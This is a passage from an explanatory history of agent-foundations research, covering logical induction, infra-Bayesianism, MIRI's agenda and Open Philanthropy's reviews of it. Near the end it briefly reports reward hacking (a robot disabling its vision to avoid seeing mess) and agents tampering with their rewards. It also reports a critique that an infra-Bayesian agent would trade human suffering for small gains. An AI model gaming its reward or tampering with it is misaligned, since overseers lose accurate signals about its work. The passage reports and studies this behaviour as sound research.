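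Demski's 2012 procedure also had this property. The improvement is the second theorem, provability induction. If a program can efficiently write down a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches one dollar as n grows, even if proving the theorems takes far longer. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. A trader can buy the claim about one input whenever it costs less than 95 cents, wait for the program to finish, collect the dollar and move on to a later input. To stop this, the market has to start pricing such claims correctly long before anyone has checked them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

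The third theorem covers statements whose truth follows no usable pattern. If a fraction p of them is true, and no strategy of the permitted kind can pick out a subset with a different frequency, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches p. For digits of π that are too remote to calculate, the price of "this digit is a 7" should therefore approach 10 cents. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader could keep buying shares and earn an average of 2 cents on each.

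This applies only to digits very far along in π. A program can calculate the nth digit in time that grows only as a power of n, so a logical inductor must eventually assign accurate probabilities to the nth digit by day n. The paper's example uses positions given by the Ackermann function. Under its usual definition, these begin 3, 7, 61, and the next has far too many digits to write down.

Logical inductors also develop accurate beliefs about themselves. For a series of statements of the form "the price of this statement on day n is below 80 cents", the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will fall above or below. Christiano and his co-authors had described this behaviour in 2013, and a logical inductor is an algorithm that learns it.

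Gödel's theorem doesn't make a logical inductor break down either. In 2003 Yudkowsky told Legg that people believe the axioms of arithmetic are consistent because nobody has found a contradiction. A logical inductor similarly comes to assign a high probability to the claim that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will fail, for any search length a program can specify. But its probability for the unrestricted claim that no contradiction exists never reaches one, since the axioms can't prove that claim.

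Another result, about self-trust, is that a logical inductor's current probability for a statement approaches its expectation of the probability it will assign later. Roughly, if it assumes that it will one day give a statement a probability above 95%, it already gives the statement at least about 95% under that assumption. The theorem allows exceptions when the statement is about the future probability itself. Such trust matters for an AI that expects to become more capable, since it has to decide whether to rely on conclusions it can't yet check.

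### Slow, and only in the limit

Nearly all these guarantees concern the limit, and none includes a useful deadline. If someone could calculate how long a theorem's price needs to come within any given distance of one dollar, they could test whether any statement is a theorem. They would search for a proof while also checking whether the price had failed to come that close in the calculated time. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a statement that isn't a theorem stays below some level short of a dollar. No computer can decide in general what is provable, so none can calculate these deadlines.

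Even good prices can look badly calibrated for a while. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the statements in each group are all true if a different unpredictable digit of π is even, and all false otherwise. A price of 50 cents is right for each statement. But if the group of 1,000 turns out true, at least 90% of all the statements so far are true, and if the next group turns out false, at least 90% are false. In his slides *Logical Induction*, Critch (2016), who co-wrote the paper, concluded that a gambler needs to be calibrated only on series of bets that are settled quickly enough.

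The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it runs a growing number of traders and finds its prices by trial and error. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff induction, whose method of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones has useful counterparts throughout machine learning. Similarly, someone might choose a narrow subject and a set of fast traders, then approximate the prices with standard numerical methods. They propose this as an experiment and give no evidence that it would work.

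For decision theory, the algorithm's most important gap is that it can't direct its computation to the one calculation a decision depends on. It also doesn't guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true. Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved, a mathematician could explain that a counterexample would imply the existence of an unusual kind of elliptic curve. Once there is a proof, anything follows logically from a counterexample. "Logical Induction" predicts that a logical inductor's beliefs will be reasonable before the proof arrives, but has no theorem showing this. Functional decision theory needs this kind of reasoning about an agent's own decision function.

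The five-and-ten problem also recurs with logical inductors. Garrabrant found that an agent using one can keep taking the five if traders early in the list bet that taking the ten would yield nothing. Those bets apply only if the agent takes the ten, which it never does, so the traders never lose money. AIXI gets stuck in the same way with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior.

The case for using the result in alignment rests on an analogy with Bayesian inference, to which some methods for training neural networks relate. The paper argues that engineers will likewise find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate their approximations to an ideal algorithm with known behaviour. According to the summary of Critch's 2016 talk *Logical induction*, MIRI wanted to reason about highly advanced AI systems before they exist, to develop models of safety and control. That is a reasonable hope,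 but it depends on someone finding an approximation that keeps some of the ideal algorithm's guarantees. The theorems also don't determine what an agent will try to achieve, because they concern only its beliefs.

### Giving up strict conditioning

The result did more to change researchers' idea of a perfect reasoner. Unlike a Bayesian, a logical inductor can change its prices without conditioning on any single observation, because its traders have had more time to calculate.

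In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski connected this with an older philosophical position. According to LessWrong's page on *Radical Probabilism*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey invented the position, which rejects the strong link between conditional probabilities and how people should update. Demski thought few readers had absorbed the lesson of his earlier essay on logical induction, *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, whose title alludes to Yudkowsky's 2005 defence of Bayes.

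Jeffrey's best-known example is a glimpse of cloth by candlelight. Suppose the cloth is either green or blue, and the glimpse raises someone's probability for green from 0.3 to 0.7. To condition, they would need a sentence that states exactly what they saw, and they may have none. Jeffrey's rule works from the new probabilities directly. If a green cloth would sell tomorrow with probability 0.4 and a blue one with probability 0.8, the chance of a sale falls from 0.68 to

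0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52

Ordinary conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which one of the colours becomes certain. Radical probabilists also allow changes of belief that don't fit the rule, such as revising an estimate of how well green cloth sells after more thought.

This seems to conflict with the betting argument for conditioning. Suppose Anna gives a statement H a probability of 0.8 if E happens, but a bookmaker knows that on learning E she will actually move to 0.5. He sells her a ticket on H for 80 cents, with a refund if E doesn't happen. If E happens, he buys the ticket back for 50 cents and makes 30 cents. This works only because he knows in advance whether her probability will end up above or below 0.8. If both are equally likely, he has no sure profit. The argument therefore rules out only predictable departures from conditioning.

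Logical induction makes that weaker requirement precise. Present prices must match expected future prices, and no efficient trader can profit forever from a predictable drift. Conditioning a logical inductor's probabilities on a new axiom still produces a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms.

One reader of Demski's essay asked which bookmakers count, since a much more powerful one could work out how the reasoner thinks, predict its changes of mind and profit from them. The criterion offers no protection against such a bookmaker because it covers only traders below a certain level of computing power. But any reasoner with limited computing power is vulnerable in the same way, including one that tries to follow Bayes' rule and makes mistakes in the arithmetic. *Implications of Logical Induction*, a LessWrong sequence, questions other basic principles of probability and decision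 theory.

### New directions in 2026

LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists new work from 2026 on these questions, including *Two Paths from Logical Induction*, a series that Ashe Vazquez Nuñez began in September. The opening essay argues that the criterion is too strong. Vazquez Nuñez thinks an intelligent reasoner should give each binary digit of π a probability of about one half until it calculates that digit, whereas a logical inductor must eventually know the nth digit by day n. One suggested remedy is to protect the market only against traders with simple programs. This might produce something easier to approximate, but Vazquez Nuñez hasn't yet found a version that seems principled.

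The first of the two paths is a theory of action. If a robot arm moves whenever a predictor expects it to, the predictor will learn that some of its beliefs come true because it holds them. Vazquez Nuñez proposes to define actions as beliefs of this kind. However, a logical inductor's prices settle down, so its uncertainty about what it will do fades. If choosing means being uncertain about one's own next step, the agent has less and less choice as it becomes more rational. Richard Ngo, whose essay *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* appeared in June 2026, has suggested returning to the 2013 work on probabilistic logic. Its reasoners always remain very slightly uncertain about their own beliefs, and its fixed-point theorem allows many solutions, which might leave room for a choice among them.

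The second path concerns the order of the traders. Garrabrant regarded an agent that keeps taking the five as a failure of decision theory. Vazquez Nuñez suggests that such an agent simply prefers the five, and that the order in which an inductor considers its traders could explain how an agent comes to have stable preferences. This may be a useful description of behaviour, but it does not solve the problem for someone who built the agent to maximize money, because the agent's preferences still come from an arbitrary list of traders and not from the goal its designer wrote down.

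## Replacing one prior with a set: infra-Bayesianism

A logical inductor learns any pattern that its traders can exploit, even if it could never compute a full description of the world. But it only sets prices, whereas an agent also has to act. In August 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how agents can learn and act when they cannot compute such a description. They began to set it out on LessWrong in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Most of the ideas were Kosoy's. According to Daniel Filan (2021), who interviewed her for a podcast, she was a software engineer who had started alignment research about five years earlier.

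Kosoy's wider programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to prove how an AI will behave over time in an environment it doesn't know at the start. Most existing proofs of this kind assume realizability, which fails when an agent can't compute an exact description of the world it is part of. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Brittany Gelb quotes Kosoy's complaint that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

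One of Gelb's readers objected that an agent can sometimes identify a rule it can't compute. Suppose an unknown rule takes any network of points and gives the size of either the largest group whose points are all linked to each other or the largest group with no links. Both sizes are very hard to calculate for large networks, but the agent can tell the rules apart by asking about 100 points that are all linked to each other, for which the first rule gives 100 and the second gives 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a learnable list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe.

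### From one probability to many

Economists had studied a similar problem for decades. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainty that they can't. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls, one with 50 red and 50 black and the other with an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this preference, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the second urn.

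A credal set can explain it. This is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its limits) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). For someone who knows nothing about the second urn, the set contains every probability of red from 0 to 1. Learning that at most 25 balls are red would shrink the range to between 0 and 0.25.

An agent with a credal set chooses the policy with the best worst case:

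π* = arg max(π) min(P) E[U | P, π]

where P ranges over the distributions in the set and E[U | P, π] is the expected utility of following policy π if P is correct. Suppose someone thinks the probability of red in the second urn is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the prize is $100. A bet on either colour is worth $25 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the first urn. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if by this rule. The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of such imprecise probabilities in a 1991 book.

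### Learning half a pattern

Suppose an agent receives a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern it can learn. If the agent is Bayesian, each of its hypotheses must assign probabilities to the odd bits too. Say it has two hypotheses. Under the first, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are 0 with probability 0.9. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin toss.

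When an odd bit is 1 and the next bit is 0, the first hypothesis gives that pair a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.25, so each such pair raises the odds of the second hypothesis by a factor of 2.5. If more than about 58% of the odd bits are 1, the Bayesian becomes nearly certain that the even bits are random, although they have all been 0. Kosoy described this kind of failure to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

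The Bayesian could avoid it by treating the odd bits as fair coin tosses under both hypotheses, so that they cancel out of the comparison. But then the agent will act on that probability of one half. Suppose it can bet on each bit, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. It will value each bet on an odd bit at 5 cents, but it may lose $1 every time.

An infra-Bayesian agent can represent the partial hypothesis that every even-numbered bit is 0 as the set of all distributions that assign it probability 1. The set is convex, since averaging two such distributions gives another. It allows any behaviour of the odd-numbered bits, even one that no computer could generate.

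| Choice | Worst case on an even bit | Worst case on an odd bit |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 | +$1.10 | −$1 |
| Bet on 1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Don't bet | $0 | $0 |

The agent therefore bets on 0 for every even bit and never bets on odd ones, which guarantees $55 over 100 bits without requiring a probability for any odd bit.

The agent could do slightly better with a fair coin that nothing else could read. If it let the coin choose its bets on odd bits, it would earn an average of 5 cents per bet, whatever the bits turned out to be. But Kosoy and Appel treat any source of randomness as part of the world. The source might be biased or insecure, so the agent can rely on it only if the agent's hypothesis implies that the source is reliable.

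Averaging over the credal set would produce a single distribution again, with the same weakness. Gelb illustrates this with Omega, a powerful predictor who asks one of two yes-or-no questions. The answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no, and the stakes are the same as before. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice of question. Whichever question he hears, he must give either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least one half, so he always expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting. But Omega picks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right about both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round.

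Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, doesn't bet, because for every way she might answer, her credal set includes a distribution under which she would lose. Bob could avoid losing by supposing that his answers affect the truth, which Gelb considers an odd belief about causes. A Bayesian that learns from experience might well adopt that belief after enough losses, so the example shows that Bob's assumptions don't fit his situation, but not that every Bayesian would keep losing.

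An infra-Bayesian agent can also spread a prior over several partial hypotheses. It scores a policy by finding the worst-case result within each set and averaging these results, weighted by the prior. If one of the sets contains the true environment and the agent can learn which, it will eventually do about as well as the best guarantee for that set.

### Keeping track of what didn't happen

Worst-case reasoning makes it harder to update on evidence. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". Its reward follows one of two sets of rules, and it has no probability for either. Under the Copy rules, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the Reverse rules, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

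Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands, which is worth 0.5 under Copy and 0.75 under Reverse. Once the coin lands heads, each answer earns 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so an agent that ignores what would have happened had the coin landed tails has no reason to keep to its plan.

The solution is to remember what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails, weighted by the probability of tails. This is 0.5 under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse.

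| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent now says "tails", as planned. Each member of its credal set has become a distribution scaled down by the probability of what the agent saw, plus a number for the utility it expected if it had seen something else. Like an updateless agent, it gives weight to worlds it has ruled out, but it still updates.

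Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule, which they described as a way of ordering policies. She claims novelty for the rule's mathematical form, its use in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), and its application to problems like Newcomb's.

### Predictors and contradictions

In Newcomb's problem the contents of the box depend on the agent's policy, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to the agent's actions. Kosoy and Appel handle this by including in the set one environment for each prediction the predictor might have made. They also add a rule that an agent whose action contradicts the prediction goes to "Nirvana" and receives an infinite reward.

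| Policy | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Because Nirvana is never the worst case, the agent in effect considers only correct predictions and takes one box. A critic on LessWrong objected that this adds an outcome only to ignore it, and that one could cross out the impossible cases instead.

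Later versions come close to doing that. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, which Gelb published in December 2025, uses distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than one. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction. The agent minimizes its worst-case expected loss. Missing probability adds nothing to an expected loss, so a contradiction never raises it.

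We can set the losses in the counterfactual mugging at 0 for winning $10,000, 0.99 for no change, and 1 for paying $100. If an agent would pay but Omega expected it to refuse, the contradiction appears only when the coin lands tails. When it lands heads, the agent wins nothing, so this case still contributes 0.5 × 0.99 to the expected loss.

| Policy | Omega expected payment | Omega expected refusal | Worst loss |
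|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agent pays, as an updateless agent would. Gelb's method also gives the best policy in a case called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. The letter states this condition. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment would be evidence that there are no termites. But paying doesn't prevent termites, so owners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, while owners who would refuse lose $10,000.

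The method fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. Even if the agent would do so, the predictor may wrongly expect it to take both and leave the second box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it has no chance to prove the prediction wrong. This false prediction is the worst case for every policy, so the agent can guarantee itself only $1,000. Gelb's theorem excludes such problems by requiring pseudocausality, which roughly means that the outcome does not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises.

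Small errors by the predictor restore the right answer. Suppose the second box is still full 1% of the time when the predictor expects the agent to take both. If the false expectation lasted for 500 rounds, the chance of seeing no contradiction would be only about 0.7%. Kosoy has argued that the original failure is acceptable. To learn at all, an agent must abandon a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, so it can't also follow a plan for that event based on the same hypothesis.

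### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

An agent can't work out where it is in the world from credal sets alone. In November 2021, Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism as a theory of naturalized induction. Kosoy explained the problem to Filan by imagining that someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. An AI whose hypotheses predict camera data might consider the theory that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black. This exception is short when described in terms of the data but extremely complicated in terms of physics, because the laws would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe.

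A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from outside, including which computations run in it. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs that code. It should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. It can mostly ignore universes that never run its code. Unlike AIXI, it can consider what happened before it existed, such as how it was built.

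The theory also weakens Christiano's argument about manipulative programs, because physicalist hypotheses don't need to describe where to find the agent's data. They are still longer than the laws of physics, because they must include probabilities for the results of computations the agent hasn't run.

The agent's utility depends on which computations the universe runs. The theory's most serious problem is that its mathematics doesn't allow any computation to have negative value. David Matolcsi, who studied the theory for three months, pointed out that such an agent would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy's best answer was that the universe is probably finite, so a hell would take up space that could hold something better. Matolcsi replied that the agent would still put people in labour camps if this helped it colonize space slightly faster. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*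 page lists Marcus Ogren's April 2025 proposal, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, whose title refers to dropping this restriction.

### Pessimism and relevance

An agent that always prepares for the worst can still make ordinary choices. A reader of Kosoy and Appel's introduction imagined an agent choosing between slot machines while a meteor might crash through the ceiling. Suppose the agent gives a 95% probability to the machines working normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is death whichever machine it plays. That hypothesis therefore adds the same amount to every machine's score, and the agent chooses the better machine.

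The reader answered that some actions, such as saying a tearful goodbye, would still be worthwhile before a meteor strike. The reply conceded that the agent will spend its time on goodbyes if the meteor and the normal game belong to a single credal set. If they are separate hypotheses, the agent will say goodbye only when it gives up very little by doing so.

The agent's behaviour therefore depends on which possibilities get probabilities and which are grouped in a set. One suggestion is to start with a simplicity prior that is too hard to compute and replace each of its hypotheses with a vaguer one that the agent can handle. This would bring back the universal prior's arbitrary choice of machine, and someone would also have to decide what each vaguer hypothesis leaves out.

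Matolcsi published a mostly critical review in February 2023. He found many definitions and conjectures, but very few proofs that infra-Bayesian agents have a desirable property that AIXI lacks. He thought this unsurprising, since only two people had worked on a hard problem for a few years. In a companion post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, he concluded that infra-Bayesianism improved on the classical guarantees when none of the agent's hypotheses is true, but he couldn't tell by how much. He also noted that infra-Bayesianism doesn't address traps, the irreversible mistakes that an agent can discover only by making them.

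He also doubted, more broadly, that any such ideal would help with real AI. He accepted that ideals can be informative: one can prove that a perfect chess player avoids a well-known four-move checkmate, and so expect strong players to avoid it too. But he expected the first very powerful AI systems to be a mass of improvised methods, as people are. He argued that a better theory of ideal agents wouldn't have helped British generals predict Napoleon.

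The same doubt applies to agents built on language models, which nobody designed to follow a worst-case rule. Adam Shai and colleagues found Bayesian probabilities inside small transformers, but that doesn't resolve the doubt, because infra-Bayesianism is meant for worlds too complex for a network to model completely. Kosoy hopes researchers will either learn how trained networks approximate an ideal agent or build AI on principles they understand better. She has said she would be happy if someone found a better framework.

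### From definitions to bounds

Since the review, Kosoy and others have proved more of the guarantees that Matolcsi found missing. These guarantees usually limit an agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis. In 2024 Kosoy published bounds for agents that choose repeatedly among options with imprecisely known rewards. Total regret over n rounds grows roughly as √n, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

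*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends a more general tool, the decision-estimation coefficient, to credal sets. The coefficient applies to an agent that has an estimate of how the world responds to its actions. It measures how much regret the agent must risk, even with the best choice of actions, if the truth is a different model that those actions would hardly distinguish from the estimate. When the coefficient is small, the agent can choose actions so that it learns something whenever its regret is large. A strict version of the coefficient ignores every model beyond a certain distance from the estimate. The paper's "fuzzy" version can give half weight to a model at twice the permitted squared distance, counting half the regret that model would cause.

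*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) is one academic parallel to this work. It uses credal sets when the data an AI encounters in use differ from its training data. The paper infers a credal set from several training datasets and derives bounds on the resulting error, including when no hypothesis is exactly right.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies learners that may give several answers at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. In the sequence whose even bits are all 0, "0 or 1" would be correct for an odd bit but a mistake for an even one, because the true hypothesis allows only 0 there. The learner can't always tell when it has made such a mistake, since seeing a 0 doesn't reveal whether a 1 was possible. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N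 rounds stays constant, grows as √N, or grows as N.

Three papers from 2026 deal with the amount of computation required, which earlier work on infra-Bayesianism had mostly set aside. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives fast prediction algorithms that make few mistakes on sequences with a simple structure. One measure of simplicity is the size of the smallest set of instructions that builds the sequence by joining earlier pieces. For example, about a dozen instructions can build a sequence of 2,048 symbols by starting with 01 and doubling the result ten times.

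Another measure is the number of states in the smallest automaton (a simple machine with a fixed memory) that can read a position in the sequence digit by digit and output the symbol there. Two states are enough for the irregular-looking sequence 01101001…, because each symbol depends only on whether its position, counted from zero and written in binary, has an even or odd number of 1s.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) adds three more measures and presents them all as possible substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity that a computer can work with. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) examines the trade-off between how efficient such algorithms are and how many patterns they can express. The algorithms' bounds are for sequences that are simple as a whole. A sequence whose odd bits follow no pattern is complex by both measures in the first paper, however regular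 its even bits are. The bounds therefore offer little help when only the even bits follow a pattern, a case that a credal set handles easily.

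## From forum posts to a funded research programme

Many of the people who turned these arguments into theorems worked for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, or attended its workshops. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its current name in 2013. According to a history that MIRI published in January 2024, its first aim was to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003, the year he challenged AIXItl, the institute had turned to alignment. From 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities, including the one around LessWrong.

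### From community-building to mathematics

*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records a May 2011 discussion of whether the institute had produced anything useful. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype, thought its main contribution was pointing out the problem. He also mentioned that it was working on a decision theory that would stay consistent when an AI could rewrite its own code. Karnofsky compared building safety tools so early to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet. Tallinn answered that he put the probability of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits", so doing nothing seemed much worse to him. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, suspected that concepts such as "friendly AI" wouldn't apply at all to what eventually happened.

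The institute began holding research workshops in late 2012, and a small group produced its first results. Four people, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, wrote the 2013 draft on probabilistic logic, and the same four wrote the FairBot paper with LaVictoire and Fallenstein. By then the institute had made technical research its main activity.

### The agenda and its sources

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the research plan in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that testing alone can't show that a very intelligent system is safe. Their example was a search program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It wouldn't have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features its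 designers thought relevant. For a system smarter than people, Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact statement of the problem it was meant to solve before anyone had to judge whether a practical design solved it.

They chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, and that would be unsafe to rely on an AI to solve. Solutions also had to help with alignment specifically. They acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people more like general AI research.

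| Problem on the agenda | Earlier discussion online | Main works cited |
|---|---|---|
| Induction by an agent inside its world | Bensinger and Yudkowsky on naturalized induction | A LessWrong post by Bensinger |
| Goals about the world instead of observations | Dai's 2002 reply to Hutter | MIRI reports by Soares and de Blanc |
| What would follow if an agent chose differently | Yudkowsky on copies, 2003; Dai's updateless theory, 2009 | Academic decision theorists; a MIRI report on Dai's theory |
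| Probabilities for unproved mathematics | Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine", 2009 | Gaifman, Demski, Hutter and Christiano |
| Trust in a smarter successor | Yudkowsky on minds that change themselves, 2008 | A 2013 MIRI draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff |

The last problem arises because an agent can't check everything a smarter successor will do. If it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter. The agent would instead have to conclude that the successor is reliable because the two reason in similar ways, but a system of logic that proves its own reliability is inconsistent. The agenda's two remaining topics, AI that accepts correction and AI that learns what people value, owe less to the arguments about induction.

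The citations show little of this history. Of the 56 works in the bibliography, one is a LessWrong post, one is a post on Christiano's blog and 14 are the institute's own reports. Soares and Fallenstein credit Dai with updateless decision theory but cite someone else's report on it. They don't cite Dai's 2002 email, although the agenda makes the same argument about reward signals. They cite the philosopher David Lewis for the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. Lewis argued in 1979 that the dilemma is a form of Newcomb's problem, 24 years before Yudkowsky proposed his Golden Law.

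The bibliography is direct evidence of a forum origin only for naturalized induction. For the other problems, the link is that Yudkowsky, Christiano and Demski wrote both the forum posts and many of the reports. That is good evidence that the forums shaped the institute's choice of problems, but researchers might have studied them anyway. Gaifman, for example, had worked on probabilities for mathematical sentences since 1964.

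### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, assessed this research in unusual depth. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about programs that reason about themselves. Four of the five had been written up, and each of those was reviewed by two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Chris Olah). Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to compare impressions.

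Several of these people had already taken part in the debates. Steinhardt had attacked Bayesianism on LessWrong, Christiano had co-written some of MIRI's best-known papers, and Dewey had shown in 2011 that agents like AIXI will tamper with their rewards. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, later co-wrote the paper on reckless and timid theories. They knew the subject well, so it is hard to dismiss their doubts as outsiders' misunderstandings.

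The sample was biased, though, because Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid judging papers that Christiano had helped write. This left out FairBot and reflective oracles, two of the results closest to the original forum arguments. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

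Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that built a form of self-reference into a theorem prover, which one reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

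Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its assessment, and it wanted to recognize that MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it. MIRI (2016) announced the award as its largest grant to date.

Open Philanthropy published many of the reviews, without the reviewers' names, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Soares accepted many of the criticisms in his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). One outside reviewer had found gaps in a central proof, and Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. Another thought that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer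 science sensibilities". Soares answered that the researchers deliberately looked for problems that didn't suit established methods, because others were less likely to solve those.

The most substantial criticism came from an adviser who questioned guarantees that hold only in the limit. A system guaranteed to detect every pattern eventually can be dangerous in the meantime, because the guarantee doesn't prevent it from being certain of something false until it has done more computing. Detecting every pattern isn't necessary for safety either, if the system is appropriately uncertain. The adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a common method for training agents by reward. Researchers had found that Q-learning systematically overestimates how good situations are, and a modified version corrected this in practice.

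Soares agreed that such research was valuable but thought the machine learning community would do it anyway. He described MIRI's method as "starting with things like Solomonoff induction and working inwards". He argued that practical systems would use heuristics, but that a heuristic that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either. He traced most of the disagreement to his beliefs that advanced AI would be much harder to align without understanding the principles of its reasoning, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of advanced AI came first. The reviews couldn't settle either point because they mostly assessed the quality of particular papers.

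In comments that Soares attached, Yudkowsky argued against judging the work by its mathematics. He expected useful safety techniques to have simple cores that would fill about three paragraphs and look obvious afterwards, and he took a long, difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject. That may be right, but it leaves an outside funder with very little evidence for judging the work.

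A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher generally considered outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, so the increase depended heavily on one person's judgement.

### Alignment research with other roots

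While these reviews were under way, the four advisers were working on a different approach, which they and two colleagues, John Schulman and Dan Mané, published in June 2016 as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Most of its examples involve an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase, try something dangerous while exploring, or fail in a building unlike the ones it had trained in. The robot might also switch off its own vision to avoid seeing any mess, which the paper calls reward hacking. This is essentially Dai's objection of 2002, but the six researchers proposed to study it through experiments on machine learning systems.

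The following year Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei, Legg and two colleagues published a method for training an AI on human preferences. A person watches pairs of short video clips of the AI's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and the AI then trains to earn high scores from that network. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip.

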